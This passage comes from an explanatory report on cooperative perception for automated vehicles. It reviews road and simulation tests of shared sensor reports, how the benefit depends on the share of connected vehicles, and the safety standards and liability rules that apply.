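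A city could also earn an exception for a particular roadside unit. If the unit detects 300 pedestrians in a row, its operator can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians. But someone has to check those detections independently, and the result applies only to similar weather, light and traffic.

### Tests with real cars

Shan, Narula and colleagues at the University of Sydney went much further than the caution-only policy. In *Demonstrations of Cooperative Perception* (2020), they had a car drive itself without using its own sensors to detect pedestrians. The car relied on reports from one roadside unit, a tripod with two cameras and a lidar, which could detect pedestrians up to about 20 m away.

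On a closed site with 55 m of straight road, a pedestrian ran towards a marked crossing. The car predicted the pedestrian's path up to 1.5 seconds ahead, began braking before the pedestrian reached the crossing, stopped and then drove on. Its speed was limited to 11 km/h, at which it could stop in about 2 m. A safety driver was on board, and a separate lidar system could trigger an emergency stop.

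In a simulator, the car drove at up to 18 km/h and steered around a pedestrian crossing the road. On a public street, a person drove the car, which received the position of a pedestrian behind a corner building seconds before its own cameras could detect them. Shan and colleagues demonstrated automated driving on outside reports only in simulation and at low speed on a closed site. They did not measure how often such driving would fail.

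Qu and colleagues tested their system with two Toyota Sienna minivans at real intersections where other vehicles were hidden from view. One minivan sent object reports to the other by radio. The receiving car's planner was the same in both conditions.

| Measure | Own sensors only | With shared reports |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest predicted time to a collision | 2.05 s | 6.62 s |
| Deceleration needed to avoid a crash | 0.312 m/s² | 0.060 m/s² |
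| Shortest distance to the conflict area | 2.01 m | 4.12 m |
| Planning steps that broke a safety limit | 18% | 2% |

These are the most direct measurements of the effect on driving, and all four support the same conclusion. Getting from sensing to a plan took 89 milliseconds on average, so the reports arrived early enough to be useful. But Qu and colleagues do not state the number of runs, and nobody crashed in either condition. The average deceleration needed without sharing was about a twentieth of hard braking, so many encounters were probably not close to a crash. The study also did not measure false braking, the main risk of the caution-only policy.

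Roundabouts have received less testing of this kind. In *Towards Collective Perception Hybrid Testing in a Roundabout Scenario with AVs*, Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues (2026) present a method and plan for testing a real one-seat Renault Twizy among simulated vehicles, but no driving results. Their simulation, discussed earlier, measured how much of a roundabout the cars could observe, not how safely they drove.

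### Driving on shared reports in simulation

Redmill and Srinivasan connected their system for merging reports to a planner that allows for errors in an object's position. Twenty times a second, it plans the next two or three seconds, carries out the first step and plans again. It surrounds each object with an ellipse that the car must not enter and enlarges the ellipse by a margin:

margin = z × standard deviation of the position

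The accepted risk determines z, which is 2.33 for a risk of 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%. If the position has a standard deviation of 0.3 m along one of the ellipse's axes, a 1% risk requires a margin of 0.70 m in that direction. When the planner finds no path that meets all its limits, the car slows along its current path and stops if necessary.

The planner allows a total risk of 10% over each planning period and divides it among the objects that come close to the car's path. If 10% were the threshold for braking, it would imply that a missed hazard is only nine times as bad as needless braking. The planner's approximations err on the safe side, so the actual risk from position errors should be below 10% if its other assumptions hold, including that the car knows its own position perfectly. The margins account for uncertainty about where an object is, but not about whether it exists.

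In the first cooperative test, three of the four vehicles had radios. One of them had to turn left at a T-junction while a hidden car without a radio approached from the right. Using reports from the other two connected cars, the turning car completed the turn without a collision and strayed at most 1.3 m from its intended path. In the second test, at a four-way intersection, four of the five vehicles had radios, and one of them reported a stationary car hidden in the turning car's lane. The turning car changed lanes, passed the obstacle and merged back, whether the obstacle was near the intersection or about two car lengths away. The planner found a valid path at every step in these tests.

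In both tests, the car used shared reports to keep moving, which takes more trust in the reports than slowing down does. But Redmill and Srinivasan did not run the cooperative scenes without sharing, so their results cannot show how many collisions the reports prevented.

*CoSel* compares collisions with and without messages between cars. In 46 simulated scenarios with 175 connected cars, 21 of the cars collided with another vehicle when they received no messages and 8 did when they received them, a reduction of 7.4 per 100 cars (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 13.9). Besides object reports, the messages contained the cars' plans and an order among them, so the reports can account for only part of the reduction.

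In a harder set of simulated scenarios, the same system still had 17 collisions, 13 of them with pedestrians. In 14 of the 17, it had overruled its planner in the three seconds before the collision because the risk was too high. A car can recognise a hazard and still have too little time or space to avoid it.

Errors in shared data can also contribute to accidents. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) found that perception was 15.4% worse on average in simulated scenarios with driving violations than in those without, and that errors became more frequent as the violation approached. This is a correlation, and difficult scenes may cause both the errors and the violations. Interference with the radio link also made the systems less reliable.

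### How the benefit depends on the share of connected vehicles

A car can learn of a hidden pedestrian from another car only if both cars have radios. If a share s of vehicles have radios and only one other car can see the pedestrian, the chance that both cars have radios is s². That chance is about 6% when s is 25%, and 25% when s is 50%.

*An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern by simulating sharing on recordings of real traffic. It scored the risk that builds up while one road user is hidden from another. The score rises with the two users' relative speed and falls with the square of the distance between them. The table gives the average of the highest tenth of scores as a percentage of its value without sharing. The last row shows what the s² formula predicts.

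| Place and type of encounter | 25% connected | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin, vehicles with pedestrians and riders | 91 | 75 | 46 | 20 | 0 |
| Changchun, vehicles with pedestrians and riders | 92 | 81 | 63 | 42 | 0 |
| Merging lane, vehicles with each other | 88 | 72 | 51 | 34 | 25 |
| Simple formula, 1 − s² | 94 | 75 | 44 | 19 | 0 |

The Tianjin figures closely follow the formula. In Changchun, where traffic was denser, the risk fell more slowly. On the merging lane, a quarter of the risk remained even with every vehicle connected, because some vehicles were hidden from all the others. Wang and colleagues conclude that a substantial benefit requires 75% to 90% of vehicles to be connected. This estimate may be optimistic, because their simulated sensors detected everything in view within 75 m and messages arrived instantly.

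The benefit to an individual buyer grows faster. A driver who already has a radio needs only one other connected car with a view of the pedestrian. If 25% of vehicles are connected and three cars are in suitable positions, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them is connected. A roadside unit with a clear view helps every connected car within range, however few there are. If 6% of vehicles are connected, as on the road corridor mentioned earlier, the unit can help 6% of drivers, whereas two random vehicles would both have radios in only 0.4% of encounters.

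Wang and colleagues also simulated connected cars that send warnings to everyone. Risk fell more when 25% of vehicles sent these warnings than when 75% used ordinary sharing. The other vehicles would still need receivers, so the 25% figure understates how much equipment is necessary.

An earlier study, *Collective Perception* (2021), found that the number of connected vehicles nearby matters more than their share of traffic. It used drone recordings of two German highway sections and gave each simulated car six cameras with a range of 85 m. With 3% of vehicles connected, a car had on average fewer than one connected vehicle nearby in light traffic but almost four in dense traffic. Without sharing, cars in dense traffic had safety ratings of "bad" or "insufficient" almost half the time. Ratings reached "very good" on both sections only when more than 25% of vehicles were connected.

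Those ratings measure how dangerous a car's perception errors could be, not how the cars drove, since the cars followed the recorded paths. The researchers also switched off the control that limits radio traffic. On the busy section, it would have started holding back messages above the same 25%, so real cars might gain less than the ratings indicate.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) estimates how many crashes better detection could prevent at an intersection with 10.95 collisions a year. If automated vehicles reduced these by 30%, to 7.67, sharing detections would reduce them further, to 3.32. But this estimate extrapolates from a gain of 7.5 points in a detection score, and the same formula implies that sharing could eliminate every remaining collision if automated vehicles first prevented 86.8% of collisions. The paper calls for long-term field studies.

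### Safety standards and responsibility

Two international standards shape how carmakers argue that their vehicles are safe. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, for example when a detector works as designed but fails to recognise a pedestrian. Under both, a carmaker analyses and tests the system it is about to sell.

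A report from an unknown car is hard to include in such an argument. The carmaker did not test the sender's detector, another company may replace it the following week, and ETSI sets no minimum accuracy. The simplest solution is to show that the car remains safe whatever the messages contain, which favours the caution-only policy. Under that policy, the carmaker has to show that false reports cannot make the car brake dangerously, but it does not have to show that another party's all-clear is correct.

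United Nations Regulation No. 155, which sets cybersecurity requirements for vehicle approval, lists fake V2X messages among the threats that carmakers must consider. Its countermeasure is to verify that messages are authentic and unaltered, but this check does not show that they are true.

Regulators can approve a system that depends on outside sensors if they can examine both the vehicle and the sensors, as they did with the driverless parking garage in Stuttgart. But a public road has many senders, and no single party controls them all.

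If a wrong report leads to an injury, several parties may be responsible. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It also covers digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions, such as the traffic data for a navigation system. A manufacturer that agreed to have such a service connected to its product can be liable if the service is defective. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person, but the manufacturer may be able to recover money from that party.

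A carmaker that contracts with a city for all-clears from the city's roadside units would probably fall under these rules, because its car needs the service to pass the van at full speed. A warning from an unknown passing vehicle is different because the carmaker did not choose the sender, and a car that uses warnings only as an extra can drive without them. The carmaker would still be responsible for how its software responded, for example if the car braked hard on a busy road because of one doubtful report.
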